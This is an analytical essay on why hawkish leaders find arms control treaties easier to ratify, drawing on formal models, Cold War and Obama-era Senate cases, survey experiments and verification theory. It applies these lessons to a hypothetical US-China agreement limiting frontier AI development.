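Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (*International Security*, 2025) describes a further advantage for hawks, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz identified in 2005. A leader from a hawkish party can win votes in the political centre by turning to diplomacy, whereas a dove has an incentive to sound tougher to avoid looking weak.

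### One treaty, two presidents

A made-up example shows how much the proposer's reputation can matter. Suppose a president has signed a treaty with a rival, and senators do not know whether it is safe, meaning that the rival would keep to it. Before considering who signed it, they put the chance that it is safe at 40 percent. The pivotal senator will vote yes only if she thinks that chance is at least 60 percent. Senators think a hawk would sign 90 percent of the safe treaties a rival might offer and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, while a dove would sign all the safe ones and 80 percent of the unsafe ones.

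Suppose 40 of 100 possible treaties are safe. The hawk would sign 36 of the safe treaties and 6 of the unsafe ones, so a treaty the hawk signs has a 36 in 42 chance of being safe, or 0.86. The dove would sign all 40 safe treaties and 48 of the unsafe ones, so a treaty the dove signs has a 40 in 88 chance of being safe, or 0.45. The senator approves the hawk's treaty and rejects the dove's, even if the two texts are identical.

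The dove can get help from an endorser, an informed person whose approval persuades those who know less. Suppose the endorser is a senator with years on the Armed Services Committee who would back 90 percent of safe treaties and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If the endorser backs the dove's treaty, the pivotal senator's belief that it is safe rises to 0.79, and the treaty passes. But suppose the president has promised the endorser something in return for support, which makes the endorser willing to back 60 percent of unsafe treaties. The endorsement then raises the pivotal senator's belief only to 0.56, and the treaty fails.

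| Who supports the treaty | Safe treaties (of 40) | Unsafe treaties (of 60) | Belief that it is safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hawk | 36 | 6 | 0.86 | Passes |
| A dove | 40 | 48 | 0.45 | Fails |
| A dove and an unpaid endorser | 36 | 9.6 | 0.79 | Passes |
| A dove and a paid endorser | 36 | 28.8 | 0.56 | Fails |

With these numbers, the endorsement is enough as long as the endorser would back no more than half of the unsafe treaties the dove signs.

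### Why senators doubt a dove

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) modelled this problem for arms control. In their model, a president proposes a treaty, an endorser in Congress decides whether to back it, and a pivotal senator votes. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep its side of the deal, but the senator does not.

Each of them weighs military strength against everything else the country could buy. Their satisfaction with a given level of military spending is:

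U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, and r is the share that the rival spends. The first part of the formula is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much the politician cares about that competition and is higher for hawks.

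Suppose the rival spends 10 percent of its resources on its military and the home country spends 25 percent. A dove with a γ of 0.9 would prefer to spend 20 percent and a hawk with a γ of 1.6 would prefer 30, so the dove wants cuts even without a treaty. If a treaty brought the rival down to 5 percent, the dove's preferred level would fall to about 16 percent and the hawk's to about 23, so both would have reason to sign. But if the rival planned to cheat by staying at 10 percent, only the dove would still want to cut. A senator who sees the hawk sign can therefore infer that the rival will comply, whereas the dove might have signed either way. Kreps and colleagues call this the dove's credibility gap.

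The gap doesn't affect every president who likes arms control. In the model, a moderate dove wants deeper cuts than the senator will accept but settles for the deepest that can pass. This president needs no endorser, because even a moderate dove would refuse those cuts if the rival were going to cheat. The most extreme hawk never signs anything, since even the smallest cut the rival would accept is too much. The president who goes to China is therefore a moderate hawk, who dislikes concessions but will make them when the terms are good enough.

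### What an endorsement costs

Legislators who specialise in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. This makes their approval more convincing, but they also want smaller cuts than the pivotal senator would accept. A dove with nothing to offer them can win their endorsement only by making the treaty shallower. If the senator always approved the deeper treaty without that endorsement, the dove would send it even when it was unsafe.

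The dove's third option is to offer the endorser a side payment, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover, in return for accepting deeper cuts. An unrelated favour would work less well, because it would look unseemly and weaken the endorser's claim that the country will be safe. Kreps and colleagues call the dove's extra concessions the "ratification premium", and they count it on top of whatever the president has already given the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A dove's treaty may therefore reduce total military effort by much less than its terms alone would.

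An honest president would have to offer the pivotal senator more than the endorser. The senator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, so the offer would have to be so large that a president with an unsafe treaty could not match it. The endorser already knows, so the offer only has to make up for the deeper cuts and the lost pleasure of defeating a president from the other party.

Paying for an endorsement need not ruin it, as Kreps and colleagues show in the appendix to their paper. An endorser loses more by backing an unsafe treaty, because the country would disarm while its rival did not, and so demands a larger payment. If the pivotal senator can see the payment, a moderate one suggests that the treaty is safe and a very large one suggests that it isn't. In the model, the senator rejects a treaty if the payment for its endorsement was too large. The fall from 0.79 to 0.56 in the numerical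 example applies to a different situation, in which payment makes the endorser careless and the senator can't tell from its size whether the treaty is safe. A president who buys support would therefore do better to announce the payment than to hide it.

### What Nixon and Carter paid

Kreps and colleagues find that, across all the main treaties with Moscow since 1945, Democratic presidents have not won ratification at a significantly lower rate than Republicans. They look instead for a difference in what each president had to concede to win ratification, comparing two pairs of treaties.

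The first pair is SALT I, which Nixon signed in 1972, and Carter's SALT II. In return for its support, the Pentagon demanded new weapons from Nixon, among them the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. This was a small concession, since Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had been determined to go ahead with them anyway. Nixon also sent aides to reassure conservatives. One of them, Alexander Haig, reported that the Republican right would cause real difficulties but had "nowhere else to go". Henry Jackson, a Democrat and the leading hawk in the Senate, settled for an amendment that called for equal limits in the next agreement.

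Carter started from a weaker position. He had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1 bomber. After the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, then an aide at the National Security Council, calculated that he would need 20 of the 24 undecided senators to vote for SALT II. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had helped Carter on the Panama Canal treaties, but he wanted to run for president and came out against SALT II in June 1979.

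That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia whose views on military matters influenced his colleagues. In August he and two other senators asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent, when Carter had requested 3. Carter resisted in public, made some concessions in October, and on 12 December announced an increase of about 4 percent. Five days later Nunn joined 18 other senators in a letter complaining that America's military position was still slipping. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

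Kreps and colleagues treat this as a near success, citing the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II in the second half of August. Woolf, however, thinks the treaty probably never had the votes. SALT II is good evidence that a dove has to make more concessions than a hawk to win approval, but it can't show that the concessions work, since Carter made most of them and still didn't win approval.

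### Obama and New START

The second pair is George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty and New START, which Barack Obama signed in April 2010 to replace it. New START lowered the cap on deployed long-range warheads from 1,700–2,200 to 1,550, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts it cut less deeply than the Moscow Treaty. The Senate had voted 50 to 45 against John Kerry's attempt to strengthen the Moscow Treaty's verification, then approved the treaty unanimously. Obama's officials expected New START to pass easily too.

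The treaty's supporters needed at least nine Republican votes, and critics objected within weeks. They complained that the treaty ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had ten times as many as America, and feared that it would restrict American missile defences. Some criticism concerned Obama himself. Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, later said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they doubted Obama had got the best deal available.

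The Republicans more or less delegated the negotiations to Jon Kyl, their deputy leader in the Senate, who had helped organise the defeat of the test ban in 1999. Obama had anticipated what Kyl would want, and when he submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise the American nuclear arsenal. Officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010, while Kerry, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, put off the vote. After Republicans made large gains in the November midterms, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years.

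Kyl still withdrew his support that month. Obama left the money in place and looked for other endorsers. He found Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican whose voting record, like Kyl's, put him to the right of the pivotal senator. James Baker and Brent Scowcroft, who had served earlier Republican presidents, also backed the treaty, as did the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations published a joint article supporting it. On 18 December Obama assured the Senate in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The Senate approved it that month by 71 votes to 26, and about a third of the Republicans who voted were in favour.

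It is harder to say how much of the $85 billion was a premium. Any president would probably have spent some of it, since Obama accepted that the arsenal needed modernising, though he presented the sum as more than he would have preferred. The $4.1 billion that followed the midterms looks more like the price of votes. Kyl's behaviour also fits the model imperfectly. In the model, the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but Obama kept his offer to Kyl open after Kyl walked away, and a different endorser came forward without extra money.

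Other things had changed since the Moscow Treaty. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, New START contained a new inspection system for senators to examine, and the parties had moved further apart. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their model to distinguish a senator who fears the treaty from one who wants to deny the president a victory, because both demand the same concessions. Either way, polarisation raises the premium and tempts Democratic presidents to avoid the Senate altogether, as Obama did with Iran in 2015.

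### Reagan and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan is the best example of a hawk who won approval for a limit. He attacked détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, when he challenged Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976, and he called it a "one-way street" at his first press conference as president. In the mid-1980s he began to negotiate seriously. Goldfien attributes much of this change to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted arms control badly enough to give way on old disputes, including inspections of Soviet sites.

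After first meeting Gorbachev, in Geneva, Reagan thought he was a different kind of Soviet leader who might make practical agreements. When Gorbachev proposed reductions in nuclear weapons, some officials wanted to dismiss the offer as a publicity stunt. Reagan wrote in his diary, "We'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." He preferred to say that the United States shared the overall goal and to work on the details, which would soon show whether the offer was a stunt. In 1986 they met again at Reykjavik, where they failed to reach a deal but committed to seeking reductions.

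Gorbachev also had reason to value Reagan's reputation. In July 1986 Nixon told Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more accommodating successor. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that the American people trusted him. Gorbachev doubted that he could have achieved as much with a different type of leader.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. Only five senators voted against it the following May. Four of them were Republicans, and about nine in ten Republicans who voted supported it. Democrats supported it almost unanimously, as they probably would have under a Democratic president. Reagan's reputation as a hawk is therefore most likely to have mattered among Republicans, who had no more hawkish leader to turn to.

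But Gorbachev had made the treaty easier for anyone to support. When he came to sign it, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 percent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. The treaty's inspections may also have reassured senators. In the numerical example, the dove's treaty would have passed without an endorser if the senator had initially given it a 0.55 chance of being safe instead of 0.4. The INF Treaty vote shows that a hawk could win approval easily, but a moderately dovish president might have won it too.

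### How often will a hawk want a deal?

A hawk's credibility helps win approval only for treaties the hawk signs. Suppose the hawk in the example were much more reluctant, and signed 20 percent of safe treaties and 2 percent of unsafe ones. Senators would believe this president just as readily, because the chance that a signed treaty was safe would still be 0.87. But only 8 of the 40 safe treaties would reach them, while the dove with an unpaid endorser would get 36 approved. Anyone who wanted limits might therefore prefer the dove, despite what it takes to get the endorsement.

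Republican presidents do not seem to have been especially reluctant to sign treaties with Moscow. Kreps and colleagues list 15, from the Limited Test Ban of 1963 to New START in 2010, and Republicans signed nine of them. Republicans also held the White House for about 28 of those 48 years, so the two parties signed treaties at nearly the same rate. However, party is a rough proxy for hawkishness, and Reagan did not sign one until his seventh year in office.

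If hawks regularly make peace, people should logically stop thinking of them as hawks, and their word should lose its special value. In the numerical example, a hawk can sign every safe treaty on offer and lose nothing, but the hawk's treaty fails if senators think the hawk would sign a bad treaty more than 40 percent of the time. A president who made a series of deals for the sake of the signing ceremony could quickly lose the advantage.

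The parties' hawkish and dovish labels have nevertheless survived decades of Republican arms control, and the ratification premium is one possible explanation. The public notices treaties more than the weapons programmes agreed to in exchange for ratification. Just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty itself. A Democrat who accepts new missiles to get a treaty ratified can therefore keep a dovish reputation, while a Republican can cut missiles without such a concession and still be seen as a hawk.

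The saying comes from a December 1971 remark by Mike Mansfield, a Democratic senator, but some historians doubt that it's true. The Wilson Center's *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China* calls the idea a myth, because other American politicians had argued for engagement and even received invitations to China before Nixon. This shows that others were willing to go, but not that they could have survived the criticism at home. Nixon's trip was also an easier test than a treaty would be, because it didn't need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

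### The leader on the other side

Most of this research concerns leaders who answer to voters, but the leaders of America's usual rivals do not. Goldfien argues that doves have the advantage in autocracies. To end a rivalry, leaders must be willing to make peace with a foreign government and able to get it accepted at home. Hawks are better at getting it accepted, which matters a great deal where voters can punish a leader but less than a dove's greater willingness where they can't. Gorbachev could remove his hard-line foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without worrying about how it would look, whereas an elected dove might have kept a hawk in the job for political protection.

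Autocrats may still have to satisfy generals or party officials. But Goldfien expects a hawk to have no special advantage with these elites, because they tend to know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does and don't need to infer the facts from the leader's reputation. The best pairing would then be a democratic hawk, who can get a deal approved, and an autocratic dove, who sincerely wants one. These traits also make each leader an attractive partner for the other.

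He tests this on Reagan and Gorbachev, and on the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. Menachem Begin, a hard-liner, persuaded Israelis to give up the Sinai partly because they assumed he would not have done so without good reason. Anwar Sadat of Egypt continued the talks even as several of his foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned.

The two cases differ in geography, balance of power and stakes, which makes the shared pattern more persuasive. But both ended in peace and both had the pairing the theory favours, so they can't show how often that pairing fails or how often other pairings succeed. Goldfien himself suggests checking the full list of rivalries. Mao Zedong, who told Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists, was hardly a dove, but the theory allows for such exceptions because it claims only a tendency. For a deal between Washington and Beijing, the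 theory implies that the choice of Chinese leader could matter as much as the choice of American president.

### Who would count as a dove on AI?

In the arms control model, a dove arouses suspicion by wanting cuts whatever the rival does. The AI equivalent would be a president who wanted to restrain American developers even if China did not restrain its own. Such a president could distrust Beijing completely and still want to slow AI development out of fear of the technology. If that president assured the Senate that China would comply with a limit, senators would have the same reason for doubt that they had with Carter and Obama. The most credible advocate would be a president known to want American AI to advance quickly who had concluded that this particular limit was worth accepting.

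The usual side payment might also be harder to arrange. Obama could offer new warhead facilities and delivery systems without breaching a cap on deployed warheads. A president who negotiated a cap on training compute could offer more money for military uses of existing systems, or for chip factories and data centres. But data centres built to run AI systems can also help to train them, so a generous payment might make it easier for the United States to abandon the cap. China would notice this and might object. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, according to Kreps and colleagues, because both sides expected arms control to push effort into other areas.

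Arms control also involves few organised interests, so a president has to offer concessions to fairly few people. Kreps and colleagues note that on trade, where industries stand to gain or lose money, interest groups lobby Congress and give it their own information. A limit on frontier AI would probably resemble trade in this respect. Senators who could learn about AI from companies and outside researchers would depend less on the president's word, so a president's reputation as a dove might hurt the limit less than it hurt SALT II. But more people could ask for concessions in return for their support.

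## What do experiments show about how voters judge leaders who offer limits?

History is a poor guide to how much a hawkish reputation helps, because leaders choose when to make offers. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders pursue diplomacy with a rival when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If doves wait for safe moments, many of the failures that would reveal their disadvantage never happen. Some researchers have therefore used survey experiments, in which respondents are randomly assigned to read about a fictional president who is either a hawk or a dove. Any difference in their answers beyond chance must then come from the description.

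### An imaginary president in the Arctic

Mattes and Weeks (2018) described the best-known of these experiments, and published it in full a year later as *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In April and May 2017 they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine that it was 2027, relations with China were very tense, and the Arctic was a flashpoint. Respondents read that the president, named Richards, was either a hawk or a dove, and either a Republican or a Democrat. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had left things as they were.

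The withdrawal was unpopular whoever ordered it. It raised disapproval of the hawk by 12 percentage points and of the dove by 35, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Each president was compared with the same kind of president who left the troops in place, so the advantage doesn't reflect any general preference for hawks over doves.

Respondents next learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk and still punished the dove. A dove may therefore get little credit even for an offer that works.

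Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Respondents were more confident that the withdrawal was in the national interest when a hawk ordered it, as the formal theory predicts. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made a peaceful gesture as a moderate. With a limit on AI, confidence in the policy would help the agreement itself, but looking more moderate could make a president more popular without persuading anyone that the agreement was safe. It is hard to say how much each reason contributed, because respondents answered these questions after saying whether they approved of the president, and approving of him may have inclined them to think well of his policy too.

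### A smaller effect the second time

In *The Gendered Peace Premium*, a draft of a later journal article, Blair and Schwartz (2021) repeated the experiment with 2,141 American adults and very similar wording. Their hawkish leader had long said that "the only way to achieve peace is to be ready for war", while their dovish leader wanted to achieve peace by acting peacefully. Respondents again penalized doves more than hawks for withdrawing troops, but the gap was 12.8 points, little more than half the gap Mattes and Weeks found.

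Chance could explain the difference between the two results. The first experiment divided 1,200 people into four groups of about 300, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The margin for the second experiment is 8 or 9 points. Both experiments are good evidence that the advantage exists, but neither measures it precisely. In the second, the advantage shrank to 3.9 points once respondents learned that China had reciprocated, a result small enough that it might be due to chance. Among respondents who passed an attention check, the advantage was still 7.2 points.

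Party mattered much less than reputation. Blair and Schwartz found no clear difference in how harshly voters judged Democratic and Republican presidents for the same withdrawal, and they report that Mattes and Weeks had found none either. These results give little support to the idea that voters trust a treaty because a Republican signed it, although senators might. Mattes and Weeks did find that a dovish reputation hurt Democratic presidents more than Republican ones, so a hawkish reputation may help Democrats most.

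Blair and Schwartz mainly wanted to know whether a female president could have gone to China as Nixon did. In a separate experiment with 892 people, they didn't say whether the president was a hawk or a dove. The penalty for the same withdrawal was 11.6 points larger for women than for men, and respondents thought women less competent for it. When the president's reputation was stated, the overall gap between men and women was too small to distinguish from chance, though respondents from the other party still penalised women more. People seem to rely on a president's sex when they don't know how hawkish the president is, so a woman who wanted to limit AI might have particular reason to establish her record on defence first.

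The results for smaller groups are less reliable. When respondents knew nothing about the president's reputation, Republicans penalised women most. When they knew the reputation, the largest penalty came from Democrats judging Republican women, which Blair and Schwartz had not expected.

### The same offer seen from abroad

An agreement also has to be acceptable in the rival country, where a leader's reputation as a hawk may hurt its chances. A 2021 follow-up to the original Arctic experiment, by the same researchers, tested this with an invented Russian leader who made an offer to the United States. More than 4,500 American adults took part in two versions of the study. In one, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine military bases to Russia's seven, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The Russian leader, either a hawk or a dove, announced that he was closing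 either one base or all but two. Respondents then said whether the American president should close bases in return.

| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points (could be chance) |
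| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When Russia closed a single base, respondents in both versions were 31 points more likely to believe that the leader wanted peace if he was a dove. But this belief did little to change their minds about American bases when Russia would still be ahead. In that case, the size of the concession mattered far more than who made it, since closing seven bases instead of one raised support by 26 points. The researchers had expected a large concession to help hawks catch up with doves, because it would be harder to dismiss as a trick, but they found no clear sign of this.

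Together, the experiments suggest that the reputation that helps a leader at home is a handicap abroad. The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared, because one experiment measured disapproval of a president and the other measured support for closing bases. Both studies surveyed Americans, so they don't show whether Russians or Chinese would respond similarly. Still, the pattern fits the pairing that Goldfien favours, an elected hawk and an autocratic dove. He adds that a foreign dove can make an agreement easier for the other side's leader to sell.

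The balance of forces may matter more for AI than either leader's reputation. A cap that froze current capabilities would leave the United States ahead of China. If people in China felt as Americans did when Russia kept its lead, such a cap would struggle to win public support there, even if the most dovish American president proposed it. A cap that narrowed the lead would be more popular in China, but American voters might then feel that their side was giving something up.

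### Who can vouch for an agreement?

A president whom voters doubt can seek endorsements, and experiments have tested how far endorsements move public opinion. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine experiments conducted on about 2,000 Americans in 2012. The issues included Chinese currency policy, climate change and an airstrike on Iran's nuclear programme. The issue closest to a vote on arms control was whether the United States should finish ratifying the treaty on the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences.

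On each issue, a control group read only background information. Three other groups also read a view that many experts held. One group was told that experts held it, with no party named, another that Republican experts did, and the third that Democratic experts did. The view was the same for all three, so any difference between them came from how the experts were described.

The effect of the experts' party label depended on what people already thought. Where the parties had not divided and many people did not yet share the experts' view, every version of the message persuaded people, even when the experts came from the other party. Where the parties had already divided, experts with no party label made little difference, while partisan labels pushed the parties further apart. Guisinger and Saunders point out that an endorsement can also seem ineffective because most people already agree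 with it.

This suggests that scientists without party ties could help a limit on AI most before the parties take opposing sides on it. After that, its supporters would need well-known figures from each party, much as Obama needed Republican secretaries of state to vouch for New START. When few voters have heard of a treaty, the public may not yet have divided along party lines, even if senators have.

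Other work also finds that the effect of party leaders varies. Alley (2023) ran two experiments on military alliances and grouped each party's supporters by how isolationist and how militant they were. Leaders of a respondent's own party moved opinion in most of these groups, although some people's views were rigid. *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, published in Epicenter by Harvard's Weatherhead Center, reports that the effect of party elites differed dramatically from issue to issue, and that Trump voters cared much less than others about what those elites thought. But respondents were noticeably more likely to support complying with an obscure tribunal for investment disputes after hearing that other people in the survey supported it. If this carries over to AI, approval from a few Republican senators might reassure Trump voters less than a poll showing that people like them supported a limit.

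The effect of generals' support on public opinion is less clear. Presidents have made large concessions to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Guisinger and Saunders varied the experts' party and not their profession, so their results can't show whether the public would trust an officer more than a scientist.

### From approval to votes

The surveys tell respondents whether an invented president is a hawk or a dove, but voters often disagree about real leaders. Blair and Schwartz cite a 2014 YouGov poll in which about a third of Americans thought Hillary Clinton was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove and a third were not sure. Experts disagree too. Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation as a hawk might help him sell a deal with North Korea, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, writing alongside them, doubted that he had this advantage. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the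 effect of a reputation for most presidents, who have mixed records and whom voters already like or dislike for other reasons. For someone like Nixon, a few lines of description may well understate the effect.

Respondents also hear only one side. Nobody tells them that the president has been fooled, as opponents of SALT II told the public for months, and no rival politician promises to reverse the policy. They answer within minutes, whereas a treaty can wait a year or more for a vote. A hawk's advantage might grow during a long debate, because opponents struggle to portray a hawk as weak. It might also fade as people learn more about the agreement and rely less on who signed it.

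Senators may not react as survey respondents do. In the 2021 study of Russian offers, people who resembled political elites in age, sex, education, income and interest in politics reacted much as everyone else did. That is some evidence that the results apply to elites, but senators differ from well-educated voters in other ways. They can get classified briefings, so they may rely less on a leader's reputation, and they have their own elections to think about. A 23-point drop in a president's approval might scare some of them into voting no, but the experiments don't show how many. Public support may not be enough either, since the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 despite it.

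None of these experiments concerned AI. An experiment on AI would have to vary the president's reputation on both China and AI, because a president can be tough on China and still be known for wanting to slow AI down. It would also need a different kind of offer, because President Richards withdrew his troops without first getting a promise from China, and the survey mentioned no way of checking what China did next. Voters therefore had little besides his reputation to judge him by. A verifiable limit would give them more information, so it might matter less whether a hawk or a dove had signed it.

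## How does verification win or lose votes?

Verification lets a senator vote for an agreement without trusting the rival state or the president who signed it. In the earlier example of one treaty and two presidents, the dove's treaty failed because the pivotal senator wanted at least a 60 percent chance that it was safe and put the chance at 45 percent. Her threshold would be 60 percent if she counted a safe treaty as a gain of 2 and an unsafe one as a loss of 3. If inspectors would catch half of all cheating early enough for the United States to respond and lose nothing, the expected loss from an unsafe treaty falls from 3 to 1.5. Her threshold then drops to 43 percent, below her estimate of 45, and the dove's treaty passes even though her view of the rival and the president has not changed. If the risk of exposure also discourages the rival from cheating, the treaty is safer than she first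 believed.

Opponents of a deal can also use the demand for verification. A senator who wants no deal can insist on inspections that the rival country is sure to refuse, while appearing only to be cautious.

### The INF inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union could check their early limits on long-range missiles by satellite, because the missiles sat in fixed silos. The missiles in the INF negotiations were smaller, and their launchers could move at night, so American negotiators wanted inspectors on the ground. They required any agreement to "be effectively verifiable", according to *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an account of the talks.

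Verification is effective if a country can detect cheating early enough to respond before it matters militarily. Under this standard, small violations may go undetected. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, explains that Americans learned during the Cold War to distinguish militarily significant cheating from violations that cast doubt on Soviet honesty but had little effect on American security.

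In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of almost any missile-related facility. The Soviet Union refused, believing inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American officials then concluded they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors with the same rights could have learned about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

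The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan. Inspectors would have access to only one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Verification was still the top unsettled issue when Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel in September 1987, three months before the signing (Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*). The treaty was the first to let US and Soviet inspectors onto each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

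American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and the lopsided vote for the treaty suggests that few senators insisted on being able to detect every one.

Vaynman argues that doubts about the other side's intentions probably helped the two governments reach the treaty. A state won't sign if it is sure its rival will cheat, and it has little need for inspectors if it is sure its rival will cooperate. Intrusive inspections are worth accepting when a state is unsure, typically because political change in the rival country has made its future policy hard to predict. Gorbachev's rise made Soviet policy hard for Washington to predict. The numerical example is partly consistent with Vaynman's argument. Inspections lowered the chance of safety that the senator required to 43 percent, but she would still reject a treaty that she gave a 20 percent chance of being safe.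 A Senate convinced that Beijing breaks every promise would probably reject a limit on AI even if it came with thorough inspections.

### After detection

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he asked what would happen after inspectors caught a violation.

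Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly. He also expected the injured country to be reluctant to jeopardise its other policies over a violation that had already happened. Military responses seemed more promising to him, and Roberts describes the two kinds he distinguished. A restorative response returns the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. It is a poor deterrent, because a government that cheats will gain if nobody notices and lose nothing if somebody does. Iklé summed up the cheat's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

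The quality of the response to cheating could decide a vote. If the response comes late or falls short, so that the United States still loses 1 when inspectors catch cheating, the senator's expected loss from an unsafe treaty rises from 1.5 to 2. Her threshold then rises to 50 percent, and the dove's treaty fails again.

Iklé's question eventually arose under the INF Treaty itself. American officials began raising concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, and the State Department declared Russia in violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied it throughout and deployed several battalions with the missile. The episode shows that a government can complain about a violation for years without ending it. It is little evidence of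 whether inspectors would have caught the violation sooner, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

Sceptics think this is typical. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research group critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A witness before the U.S. House of Representatives in the 2019–2020 Congress argued instead that violations are easier to expose and reverse inside a treaty than outside it. The years of protest before the withdrawal support the sceptics' view on this point, although leaving the treaty did not eliminate the missile either.

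For AI, Finke describes one direct answer to Iklé. Each signatory would hold a key that the others' AI infrastructure needs to run, and could halt their development by withholding it. Without such a system, he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. But under this system, an American senator who wanted the power to shut down Chinese data centres would have to give Beijing the same power over American ones, which could well lose more votes than the fear of cheating.

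### When inspectors would see too much

Coe and Vaynman have turned the problem that nearly sank the INF inspections into a general theory. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it, and the watching state can respond by arming too or by going to war. A deal would save both of them the cost of that contest. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state will keep to the deal if:

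[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates, G is what the cheat would gain from success, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, which includes the loss when a programme succeeds, because a newly armed state reveals its weapons to bargain with them and the deal ends. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

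Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises to 88 percent if the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with compliance, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. The more they see, the better their own country would do in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, that country would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state expects this and won't let inspectors in. Suppose that level of access gives a 60 percent chance of detection. Both states would then accept any chance between 33 and 60 percent for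 the slower weapon. No agreement is possible for the faster one, because the watching state needs 88 percent and the inspected state can't safely allow more than 60. The inspected state's limit would in fact be somewhat lower for the faster weapon, since it would have more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could allow as many inspections as its rival wanted. They conclude that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare. They also think that domestic quarrels over arms control arise because each state refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

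That theory explains only part of the Senate's record, which includes the unverified Moscow Treaty. But it fits some cases very well. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in an open yard. They could not limit aircraft this way, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspections would have helped, but British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies British forces had.

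Legislators could wrongly conclude that China was hiding something if it kept inspectors out of a data centre for fear of spies. Senior American officials made this mistake with Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid his weapons programmes and organised his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, which the officials took as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

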